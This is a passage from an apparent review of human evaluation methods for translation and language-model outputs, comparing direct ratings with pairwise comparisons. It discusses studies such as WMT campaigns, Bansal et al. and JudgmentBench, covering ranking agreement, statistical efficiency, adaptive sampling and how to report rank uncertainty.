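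The researchers then reduced the RankME scores to wins, losses and ties and ran TrueSkill on them. In this contest, TrueSkill ranked the systems in the same order as the average scores did for all three qualities.

The order of the systems did change with the question workers were asked. Workers also ticked a box if an output left out information or added some that wasn't in the data. TGen came first for missing information and Slug2Slug for added information. An organiser who asked about one of these when collecting ratings and the other when collecting comparisons could easily mistake the difference in ranking for an effect of the method.

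#### A reversal between two language models

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) make the best-known claim that the evaluation method can change which system wins, in *Peering Through Preferences*. They built two improved versions of Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Each version drafted 64 answers to an instruction and kept the one that a scoring program scored highest. One scoring program was trained on ratings and the other on comparisons. Another language model supplied those ratings and comparisons, but people judged the finished systems.

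The test had 553 new instructions. People either compared a system's answer with one from an older model, DaVinci-003, or rated both answers from 1 to 7. With ratings, the system won if its answer was rated higher. Both evaluations counted wins, so the difference between averages and majorities can't explain a conflict between them. The table shows how much higher each improved version's win rate was than the original Alpaca-7B's.

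| System | People compared | People rated |
|---|---|---|
| Version trained on comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Version trained on ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

Ratings and comparisons both placed the improved versions above the original, but each method gave first place to the version trained on the same kind of judgment.

If there was one judgment per instruction and the win rates were independent, the difference between two systems has a standard error of about 3 points. One version's lead of 5.9 points under comparison is then about two standard errors, and the other version's lead of 0.7 points under rating is about a quarter of one. The gap between the two versions changed by 6.6 points from one method to the other, about 1.6 times the standard error of that change. That could be chance, although Bansal and colleagues report the same pattern in several variations of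 the experiment. The safest reading is that people clearly preferred one version when they compared and saw almost no difference when they rated.

#### An indirect test with paintings

Zhao and colleagues used the experts' judgments to test four versions of a program that scores paintings. They ranked the versions by how closely their scores correlated with the experts' judgments. The order was the same whether the standard combined ratings with comparisons or used the ratings alone:

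| Version | Combined standard | Ratings only |
|---|---|---|
| PSDistill | 0.709 | 0.621 |
| EvoQuality | 0.628 | 0.534 |
| PW-Distill | 0.557 | 0.482 |
| Untrained model | 0.504 | 0.461 |

This is weaker evidence than a test with comparisons alone would provide, because the combined standard includes some of the ratings. But the gaps between the versions are also fairly similar in the two columns, which suggests adding comparisons didn't favour any one version much.

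### How can single answers conflict while the order holds?

Bansal and colleagues also compared the two methods on individual answers and found that they conflicted most of the time. People rated answers by Alpaca-7B from 1 to 7 and separately chose the better answer in each of 500 pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers converted the ratings into verdicts by checking which answer in each pair was rated higher. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each combination of verdicts.

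| | Comparison: first better | Comparison: equal | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: first better** | 13.1 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| **Ratings: equal** | 12.4 | 13.3 | 15.1 |
| **Ratings: second better** | 6.4 | 9.3 | 14.2 |

The verdicts match in 40.6% of the pairs and conflict in 59.4%. In most of the conflicts (45.0% of all pairs), one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The two methods produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of all pairs. Ties were common partly because the rating scale had only seven points and people gave about 80% of the answers a score above 4.

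As with whole rankings, the conflict rate needs a baseline from a single method. For comparisons, Bansal and colleagues checked one person's verdict against the majority verdict of three others. They gave a full point for a match and half a point if only one of the two verdicts was a tie, and average agreement was 62.7%. By the same scoring, agreement between the ratings and comparisons in the table is 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, since the number of people behind each verdict can differ. Even so, switching between ratings and comparisons seems to have caused about as much conflict as having different people make the comparisons.

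The researchers think that people also weigh qualities differently under the two methods, but their examples don't show a consistent pattern. In one, from their summary, people rated a denser answer higher but preferred accuracy when comparing answers. In another, people comparing answers chose one for its density and found the alternative dull, while raters marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions.

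#### Why the conflicts cancel out

All the answers in the table came from one model, and the labels "first" and "second" are arbitrary, so the following example serves only to illustrate the arithmetic. If the first answers had come from one system and the second answers from another, the ratings would put the second system ahead by 30.0% to 29.1%, and the comparisons would put it ahead by 37.1% to 32.0%. The two methods would agree on the order of the systems even though they conflict on most of the pairs.

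An invented contest shows how stable the order can be. System A is slightly better than system B. On any question, each method has a 33% chance of favouring A, a 40% chance of a tie and a 27% chance of favouring B. Suppose the two methods' errors are independent. The chance that they give the same verdict on a question is:

0.33² + 0.40² + 0.27² = 0.34

The two methods therefore conflict on about 66% of questions, more than Bansal and colleagues found. With 1,000 questions, A leads by an average of 60 wins under each method, with a standard error of about 24. A comes first in 99.3% of contests under either method, so the two agree on the order in 98.6% of contests.

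Conflicts between ratings and comparisons cancel out only if they don't consistently favour one system. If raters favour A while comparers favour B on 20% of questions, and the reverse happens on only 5%, the conflicts don't cancel. PROMT's clumsy but accurate Russian-to-English system in 2016 is probably an example. The overall conflict rate doesn't show whether the conflicts cancel, so a study of single answers also has to report which system benefits from them.

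#### Close systems and personal standards

Conflicts are also more common when the outputs are similar in quality. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts rank long AI-written reports answering computer science questions, with two experts ranking each set of three reports. The two experts agreed on 55% of the pairs across all six systems. They agreed on 73% of the pairs comparing one high-ranked and one low-ranked system, and on 55% of those comparing the top two systems. Bansal and colleagues' answers all came from a single model, which makes frequent conflict likely under any method.

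In a smaller part of the study, experts scored each report for relevance, coverage and citation quality, and then ranked the same reports by overall preference. Some experts' preferences matched their own scores more closely than others' did. One expert's preferences most closely followed the scores for relevance and coverage, and another's followed those for relevance and how well the citations supported the claims. The experts ranked the reports straight after scoring them, so they could easily have kept the two consistent. The differences probably reflect what each expert valued in a report.

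Hwang and colleagues don't rank the systems by the experts' scores, so this part of the study doesn't show whether scores and preferences produce different orders. It supports Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's objection to averaging scores for separate qualities, since these experts didn't value relevance, coverage and citations equally. There were only five experts, so replacing one could noticeably change the overall preferences.

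### Outputs with an intended order

When two methods disagree, it is usually impossible to tell which is right. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by producing outputs whose order of quality was already known. For each of 30 legal tasks, they instructed one language model to write at an excellent, a good and an intermediate level. The levels differed in depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. An experienced lawyer confirmed that the differences resembled those in real work by junior lawyers.

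Fifty-one lawyers then judged the outputs. On some tasks a lawyer compared the three outputs in pairs, and on others the lawyer scored each output with a rubric, a list of criteria that add or subtract points. Rubric scoring is more like MQM than DA because the lawyer never gives an overall score.

The study compares the two methods' rankings as well as their reliability. For each task, Yang and colleagues ranked the three levels once by average rubric score and once by a Bradley–Terry model of the comparisons, then correlated each ranking with the intended one. They computed the 95% intervals by bootstrapping the lawyers and the tasks each lawyer completed.

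| | Rubric | Comparisons | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 | 0.758 (0.494 to 1.021) |
| Judgments that favour the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% | 12.7 points (6.7 to 18.6) |

The comparisons also took less time, with a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for a rubric score.

The gap between the methods is larger in the first row than in the second because the first row pools the judgments, which turns a moderate advantage in single judgments into a very large one in the order for each task. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If each comparison has a 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level, the majority will favour it about 93% of the time. If the chance is 54.2%, the majority will favour it only about 64% of the time. In the actual rankings, pairs of levels were in the intended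 order 91% of the time with comparisons and 57% with rubrics.

A contest between systems would also pool all 30 tasks, and the rubric might then give the intended order too. On individual criteria, the excellent outputs scored higher than the good ones in 13.3% of comparisons, lower in 11.1%, and tied in the rest. The good outputs scored higher than the intermediate ones in 13.1% and lower in 11.7%. These differences are small but favour the higher level. But pooling can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. In five rubrics the researchers examined, 67 of the 84 items matched one of the six intended qualities, but most of those 67 concerned completeness.

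#### Quality or length?

The higher-level output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a lawyer who always chose the longer text would have matched the intended order almost every time. Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons, with the lower-level output rewritten to be longer than the excellent one.

The excellent outputs had won 70.3% of these comparisons the first time. Now they won 43.7%, a fall of 26.7 points (95% interval 11.3 to 41.1). Suppose being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else changed. If Q is the advantage from other qualities and L the advantage from length, then:

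50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives 7.0 points for Q and 13.3 for L, so about two thirds of the original advantage is associated with length. If the outputs were equally long, the excellent ones would win 57.0% of the time. This is slightly above the rubric's 54.2%, although the rubric figure covers all the tasks and doesn't correct for length.

A preference for longer outputs may be reasonable, since a thorough legal analysis often has to be long, and rewriting the weaker outputs may have improved them. But the experiment makes it hard to conclude that comparisons measure legal quality much better than ratings do. The most experienced lawyers, those with at least 20 years in practice, were the least likely to choose the output meant to be better. They did so in 55.7% of comparisons, while lawyers with four to seven years did so in 74.3%. The senior lawyers may have valued length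 less, in which case their disagreement with the intended order isn't obviously a mistake.

### How much the advantage of comparisons is worth

Only two of these studies had people judge rival systems by both methods and reported both rankings. Novikova and colleagues tested three systems, as did Bansal and colleagues, and none of the six resulting pairs clearly changed order. In WMT's 2016 trial, only four of 264 pairs had a reversal that was hard to attribute to chance. If such reversals are equally rare outside translation, six pairs would very likely contain none, so these results are consistent with the evidence from translation but add little to it.

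The evidence on reliability is stronger and mostly favours comparisons, but it doesn't show that they are the better use of a judge's time. In the study of paintings, the 15 experts took about 7 hours in total for the ratings (roughly 28 minutes each) and 108 hours for the comparisons (7.2 hours each). A ranking from one expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. For ratings, the correlation between a ranking from three experts and the ranking from all five was 0.910, and three experts' ratings took about a fifth as long as one expert's comparisons. This somewhat favours the ratings, because three experts make up more of a panel of five than one does. Still, an organiser with 7 hours of expert time could collect ratings from 15 experts instead of comparisons from one.

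The studies also differ on when comparing helps. Belz and Kow found that it improved agreement on clarity but barely changed it on fluency, as Hsee's work on hard-to-judge qualities would predict. Novikova and colleagues found that side-by-side presentation helped most for naturalness, which is much the same as fluency, and least for informativeness. For paintings, the gain was larger for overall quality and artistic conception than for colour. A quality may be hard to judge without a comparison in one kind of text and easy in another, so an organiser can't safely assume that a result from one task will hold for a different one.

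Judges can also agree more because they share a shortcut. If lawyers tend to prefer the longer of two documents, they will agree more often, and a system that writes at length will rank higher. Separate ratings may reward length too, but a difference in length is most obvious when the two documents are side by side. A reliability coefficient can't show whether the lawyers agree because of length or quality. Yang and colleagues could find out only by changing the length and asking the same lawyers again.

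## Which method suits a comparison of many systems?

Ratings usually work better for comparing many systems because each score helps compare a system with all the others. Comparisons require fewer judgments than the number of pairs suggests, though, since a statistical model can estimate results for pairs that nobody judged. They are most useful for distinguishing between a few top systems of similar quality. In 2026, WMT combined the two methods. Judges scored three outputs side by side, and weaker systems received fewer judgments.

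### What a judgment costs and what it reveals

When n systems translate the same segment, scoring all the outputs takes n ratings, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons.

| Systems | Ratings per segment | Comparisons per segment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 105 |
| 48 | 48 | 1,128 |

An evaluator scoring 48 outputs reads each one once, but would have to consider each one 47 times to compare every pair. WMT's old RR screens were more efficient because ranking five outputs gives ten pairs, but covering all 1,128 pairs for a single segment would still take at least 113 screens.

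Comparisons do remove some noise. Suppose that a judge's score for an output has four parts:

score = quality of the system + easiness of the segment − strictness of the judge + random error

When one judge compares two outputs for the same segment, the segment's easiness and the judge's strictness affect both outputs equally, so they cancel out. Ratings have the same advantage if one judge scores both outputs and the analyst takes the difference between the scores, but not if the scores come from different judges or different segments.

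A comparison always loses the size of the difference. To see how much that matters, suppose the differences between two systems follow a normal distribution with small mean δ and standard deviation σ, and the organiser has N segments.

- With ratings, the average difference is δ√N / σ standard errors from zero.
- With comparisons, the better system wins about 0.5 + 0.4δ/σ of the segments. The standard error of that share is 0.5/√N, so the result is only 0.8δ√N / σ standard errors from an even split.

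The square of this factor is 2/π, or about 0.64, and it determines how many more segments comparisons need than ratings. The sign test, which counts only wins and losses, is therefore about 64% as efficient as a test on means. For example, if the true difference is 2 points and the standard deviation is 20, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 780 segments with ratings and about 1,230 with comparisons.

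If segment difficulty gave the two systems' scores a correlation of 0.6, but each system was rated on different segments, ratings would need about 1,960 segments. Comparisons therefore do better than ratings of different segments, but worse than ratings of the same segments.

The 64% figure holds only when the differences are normally distributed. When very large differences are more common than a normal distribution predicts, the sign test can be more efficient, because a few extreme scores make an average unstable. The calculation also assumes that people judge equally well whether they score or compare. If they notice more when they compare, as Belz and Kow's judges apparently did with descriptions of pictures, comparisons can recover some of the lost efficiency.

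### Comparing without comparing every pair

A simple shortcut is to compare every system with one baseline, as Bansal and colleagues did with DaVinci-003. If the baseline is one of 48 systems, that takes 47 comparisons per segment, instead of the 1,128 needed to compare every pair. But comparing two of the other systems then means subtracting one win rate from another, and both contain errors. If the errors are independent and all three systems are about equally good, each of the two needs twice as many comparisons with the baseline as they would need with each other for the same precision. Even with this doubling, the total is a twelfth of what comparing every pair would take.

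A weak baseline makes it harder to tell the leading systems apart. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first system wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0475 if the first system wins 95% of the time, so an organiser would need about five times as many comparisons with a baseline that the leaders nearly always beat as with an evenly matched one. Comparisons with a baseline also can't reveal loops, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and a system that often beats the baseline may not often beat its rivals.

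Another option is to compare some of the pairs and let a model such as Bradley–Terry or TrueSkill work out the rest. The model can place two systems that never met, provided that a chain of comparisons connects them. The choice of pairs then matters a great deal. Suppose an organiser can afford a fixed number of comparisons among 48 systems of similar quality:

- If each system meets ten randomly chosen rivals, only 240 of the 1,128 pairs ever meet. The standard error of a typical difference is still only about 5% larger than if the organiser had spread the comparisons over every pair.
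- If each system meets only its neighbours in a single line, the standard error of the difference between the two ends is nearly seven times as large, because the errors of 47 links add up.

With a well-connected design, the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of systems instead of the number of pairs. Under the same assumptions that give the 64%, about 74 comparisons provide as much information as 48 ratings of one segment, as long as each comparison provides independent evidence. That is far fewer than the 1,128 possible pairs. But 74 comparisons require reading 148 outputs, about three times as many as the ratings do, so whether they take longer depends on the task. Comparing was quicker for the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study but much slower for the art experts in Zhao and colleagues' study.

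An organiser can also choose each new pair based on the results so far. Comparisons between evenly matched systems are the most informative, so it makes sense to pair systems that seem close. But pairing only neighbours would recreate the line, so a good design also pairs some systems that are further apart. Also, nobody knows at the start which systems are close. Early comparisons may establish very precisely which of the two worst systems is better, which hardly matters to anyone who wants to find the best.

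### Mixing scores and comparisons

Ratings can supply the rough order that makes later comparisons useful. Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018) combined the two on one screen in EASL, which stands for Efficient Annotation of Scalar Labels. The judge sees several items together, as in a comparison, and scores each one on a scale. For every item, the analyst keeps a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. A score s, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, changes them as follows:

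α becomes α + s

β becomes β + (1 − s)

Suppose an item starts with α = β = 1 and receives scores of 80 and 60. Its α rises to 2.4 and its β to 1.6, so its estimated quality is 2.4/4, or 0.6. The variance of the curve falls from 0.083 to 0.048. For the next screen, the analyst picks items with a high variance and puts them beside items of similar estimated quality. Judges therefore spend most of their effort on uncertain items.

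Sakaguchi and Van Durme reported that this gave better estimates for the same effort than isolated scoring or pairwise ranking. One weakness is that the variance depends only on the number of scores and their average. An item scored 100 and 40 gets the same curve as one scored 70 twice, although the first item's judges disagree badly and another opinion on it would be more valuable.

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, keep the two kinds of judgment separate and let an algorithm choose between them. Their aim is to find the best k items in a large pool with a small budget. A rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for one item, and a comparison is a choice between two. Both depend on a hidden quality that the algorithm estimates for each item. Each round goes like this:

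1. Estimate every item's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate.
2. Set a threshold such that the expected number of items above it is k.
3. For each item, work out the expected cost of having it on the wrong side of the threshold.
4. Choose the rating or comparison that should reduce the total of these costs most for the effort it takes.

With a standard error of 1, the expected loss is 0.40 for an item whose estimate is exactly at the threshold and 0.0085 for one whose estimate is two standard errors away. The algorithm therefore concentrates on borderline items. Near the end of the budget, it switches to a rule based only on how the next judgment might improve the final selection, since little time remains to use any other information.

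Comparisons also give information about items outside the pair being judged. If A has beaten B and C has beaten D, a win for B over C suggests that A is better than D. But ratings show how good the whole pool is on average. Goldberger and Rudi warn that knowing this average makes every estimate more certain without helping to order the items, so an algorithm that rewarded any fall in uncertainty would collect too many ratings.

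In simulations, their method did better than the few existing alternatives. The case for moving from ratings to comparisons is probably weaker for DA, though, because a score out of 100 can separate a good translation from an excellent one, which a thumbs-up can't. Their method also assumes that ratings and comparisons measure the same quality. In WMT's 2016 trial they didn't, because the ratings concerned only meaning. If an organiser mixed judgments like those, a clumsy but accurate system such as PROMT might pass the early ratings and then drop in rank once the algorithm switched to comparing the leaders, so its final rank would depend partly on when the switch happened. Organisers should therefore ask annotators the same question in both kinds of judgment.

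### Spending more judgments on the leading systems

Most organisers give every system the same number of judgments, although readers usually care more about which system is best than about the order of the lower-ranked ones. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, propose a simple alternative for ratings. Judges first score every system on five segments. The organiser then repeatedly draws a system at random, with probability proportional to 1/rank, using the ranks from the scores so far. A judge scores that system on its next unscored segment, and the organiser updates the ranks.

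Take a contest with 15 systems and 570 segments, the averages for the WMT contests in the study, and enough money for a fifth of the possible judgments. If the ranks stayed the same throughout, the systems would receive roughly these numbers of scores:

| Rank | Equal sampling | 1/rank sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 498 |
| 2 | 114 | 251 |
| 5 | 114 | 104 |
| 10 | 114 | 54 |
| 15 | 114 | 38 |

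If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference between the top two systems falls by about 42%, while for the bottom two it rises by about 71%. Only the top four systems receive more scores than before.

The rule depends on which ranking mistakes are treated as most serious. Zouhar and colleagues judge a ranking by a weighted version of Kendall's tau, in which each system has a weight of 1/rank² and each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two weights. They prove that it is best to sample systems in proportion to the square root of their weights, which here is 1/rank. The square root appears because extra scores bring diminishing returns. A system's variance after n scores is σ²/n, so the hundredth score reduces it much less than the tenth. If all systems had the same weight, equal sampling would be best.

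These weights heavily favour the top ranks. With 15 systems, swapping the top two counts 11,025 times as much as swapping the bottom two, and pairs that include the top system make up 82% of the total weight. An organiser who wants to tell every team how its system did should choose more even weights.

#### The simulated gains

Zouhar and colleagues tested the rule on 290,000 human scores from 37 WMT campaigns held from 2023 to 2025, where a campaign is one language pair in one year. For each campaign, they treated the ranking from all the scores as the truth and simulated an organiser who could collect only some of them. They also tried different segment orders based on automatic estimates of difficulty. The table gives the average weighted tau.

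| Order of segments | How the analyst estimated quality | Equal sampling | 1/rank sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain averages | 0.924 | 0.951 |
| Easiest first | Plain averages | 0.873 | 0.849 |
| Easiest first | Corrected for segment difficulty | 0.873 | 0.903 |
| Hardest for their cost first | Corrected for segment difficulty | 0.942 | 0.962 |

With segments in random order, 1/rank sampling closed about a third of the gap to a perfect score. It did as well as a policy given the true ranking at every step. A more elaborate method, which estimates how likely each pair of systems is to be in the wrong order and chooses the score that would help most, reached 0.950. 1/rank sampling wastes some effort when the leader is far ahead, because it keeps scoring the leader, but that seems to have made very little difference in these contests.

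The test is slightly too easy, because the "true" ranking includes the scores that the simulated organiser collected. That ranking also contains the original judges' errors, so the gain of 0.027 shows how much sooner the organiser would have reached WMT's own result, which may not be the right one.

#### What the rule assumes

The results for easy segments first show the danger of plain averages. Here is an invented example in which A, the leader so far, has two scores and B has one:

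| System | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| B | 65 | – | 65 |

B did better than A on the only segment they share, even though A's average is 10 points higher. The correction treats each score as the sum of a system's quality and a segment's easiness. Segment 2 is 30 points easier than segment 1, so B would probably have scored 95 on it, for an average of 80. Random order avoids the problem on average, but this kind of correction is sensible whenever systems have scores for different segments.

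The proof also assumes that every system's scores vary equally, which Zouhar and colleagues say is not true in practice, and the simplest version of the method assumes that every segment costs the same to judge. A more practical worry is that a strong system could rank near the bottom after the first round by chance and then get few chances to recover. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over five segments has a standard error of 9 points. In the cESA trial by Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, only 8 points separated the first system from the sixth. The rule never stops sampling a system completely, so the order becomes correct with enough data, but the budget may run out first. A longer first round would reduce the risk.

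Judges may also become stricter as the contest goes on, because they see fewer weak translations. The simulations can't show this, because they use scores that judges had already given under the old procedure. Standardising could make matters worse, because of the problem that Knowles found with batches of different strength. The sampling rule deliberately draws most of the outputs in late batches from the leaders, so these batches would have high averages, and standardising each batch would remove much of the leaders' advantage.

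### How WMT combined the two ideas in 2026

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* reports that WMT had 60 systems in 2025 and ran a human evaluation for half of its 30 language pairs. For 2026, WMT said it would stop using automatic scores to exclude weak systems before the human evaluation, unless they were obviously broken. Judges would see all the rest, but the weaker ones less and less often.

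The judges used cESA, with three outputs and the surrounding document on each screen. With 48 systems, each segment takes 16 screens, which give 48 scores and 48 side-by-side pairs of outputs. Within a screen, the segment's difficulty and the judge's strictness cancel out, as they do in relative ranking, but the scores also show how far apart the outputs are.

Dynamic sampling does change which systems appear together. If an organiser samples the leaders more often, they will appear beside one another more often, so their scores may fall by about the half point seen in the cESA trial. The effect is about the same for all the leaders and much too small to rank them below a poor system.

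*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the judgments that WMT released. The contest had 48 systems and 23 campaigns, one for each language pair. Judges completed 102,060 annotations, not counting training and attention checks, or about 4,400 per campaign. They marked 561,481 errors.

Human translations made from scratch ranked first in the analysis. But they were available for only a few language pairs, and the systems were scored on different sets of segments, so their average can't be compared fairly with that of every other system. Kanojia and colleagues therefore compared systems on identical segments wherever they could. Their own entry, PseudoRef, was a set of translations they had selected from the output of several models. It scored 5.7 points lower than the human translations on the 1,363 segments that both covered (95% interval 4.5 to 7.0).

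The ranking also depended on how the analyst averaged the scores. The table covers 44 systems in 16 language pairs.

| Entry | Rank, averaging over segments | Rank, averaging over documents |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation from scratch | 1 | 1 |
| Machine translation corrected by humans | 8 | 2 |
| PseudoRef | 13 | 20 |

The reason is that the documents had very different numbers of segments. A software document had about 25 scored segments, while judges scored each spoken document as a single item. Speech made up 20% of PseudoRef's segments but 66% of its documents. PseudoRef averaged 63 on speech and 87 on software, so giving each document the same weight lowered its average from 75.8 to 67.4. The translations corrected by humans did well on speech and moved up.

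PROMT moved four places between DA and RR in 2016, in a field of ten. PseudoRef moved seven places in a field of 44 when the same judgments were averaged differently. A comparison method also requires a choice about averaging, since an organiser has to decide whether to count wins by segment or by document. Anyone who compares a ranking from ratings with one from comparisons should average both in the same way first.

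The uneven coverage also means that a team with a weak system learns only roughly how far behind it is. Kanojia and colleagues calculated how far PseudoRef trailed six of the strongest systems in each language pair. Three of the four largest gaps were for English to Simplified Chinese, Korean and German, where judges had scored PseudoRef on 25, 51 and 68 of 198 documents. Dynamic sampling would produce this pattern, because it gives weak systems fewer judgments, but so would a smaller budget for those languages. For Simplified Chinese, the gap was 11.3 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 16.7. For Japanese, where judges scored all 198 documents, it was 9.5, with an interval from 8.0 to 11.3.

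### Publishing a ranking of close systems

Even a good design will leave many systems too close to separate. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), by Tencent's Hunyuan team, ten annotators scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, and their scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. If all of that were random error, an evaluation with one score per output would need about 3,800 segments for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two systems. With 570 segments, it could detect only differences of about 2.6 points or more as reliably. The real requirements are lower because part of the disagreement must reflect differences in strictness, which cancel out when the same judge scores both outputs, but leading systems are often less than a point apart.

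Some reversals will therefore occur between any two evaluations. If the true scores of 48 systems were spaced half a standard error apart and an organiser ran the same evaluation twice, about 41 of the 1,128 pairs would change places, though Kendall's tau would still be 0.93. A table that ranks the systems from 1 to 48 does not show this uncertainty. If a newspaper reported that the third system had overtaken the second, the change would usually be due to noise.

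Organisers should publish clusters or rank ranges beside the scores. Kanojia and colleagues, for example, report that PseudoRef came thirteenth over segments, with a rank range of 11 to 15. When the top systems receive more judgments than the others, it also helps to publish the number of judgments for each system, because the ranges will be narrow at the top and wide at the bottom.

The number of clusters depends on the evaluation as well as on the systems. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, the same eight systems formed four clusters under WMT's ESA, five under the researchers' own round of ESA and eight under their new rating protocol. A system that is tied for first place in one evaluation and alone in second place in another hasn't necessarily become worse. More clusters aren't always better, because a protocol can consistently separate systems by a quality that readers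 care little about.

#### When to believe a reversal

When ratings put X above Y and comparisons put Y above X, the reversal is worth taking seriously only if both differences are statistically significant. If only one is, the other method may have had too little data.

This rule is strict enough for one pair chosen in advance. If two systems are equal and the two methods' errors are independent, the methods will show significant differences in opposite directions at the 5% level only once in 800 comparisons. But searching all pairs among 48 equal systems would still produce between one and two false reversals on average. Testing at the 1% level reduces the expected number to about 0.06. PROMT and AFRL-MITLL-PHRASE in 2016 count as a real reversal by the 5% standard.

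Many real reversals are missed if a reversal counts only when both methods show a significant difference. Suppose the true difference is two standard errors under each method, but in opposite directions. Each method has about an even chance of showing a significant difference, so both will show one only about a quarter of the time. An organiser who finds no reversals in a small contest therefore can't conclude that the methods agree. When a particular pair matters, such as two systems a company might buy, it is best to collect more judgments of that pair by both methods.

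#### Comparing one year with another

A score out of 100 doesn't mean the same thing in every evaluation. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, the human reference translation scored 89 under WMT's ESA and 73 in the researchers' own round of ESA. A system with 80 points in the first evaluation could easily be worse than one with 75 in the second. This limitation is more obvious for comparisons, because the strengths in a Bradley–Terry model have no fixed zero.

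To compare scores across contests, an organiser has to keep the scale consistent. Written descriptions of each level help, and so does having all the judges score the same sample outputs before they start. The most direct check is to re-enter some old systems, with the same outputs for the same segments. If an old system scored 80 last year and 74 this year, a new system that scores 76 this year would probably have scored about 82 last year, because it is 2 points better than the old one.

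That calculation assumes that this year's judges are 6 points stricter with every system, which a single shared system can't confirm. Several shared systems of different quality would show whether scores had dropped across the whole scale or only part of it. Comparing the new system with one that took part only last year also adds uncertainty, because the analyst has to combine each system's difference from the shared system, and both differences contain error.
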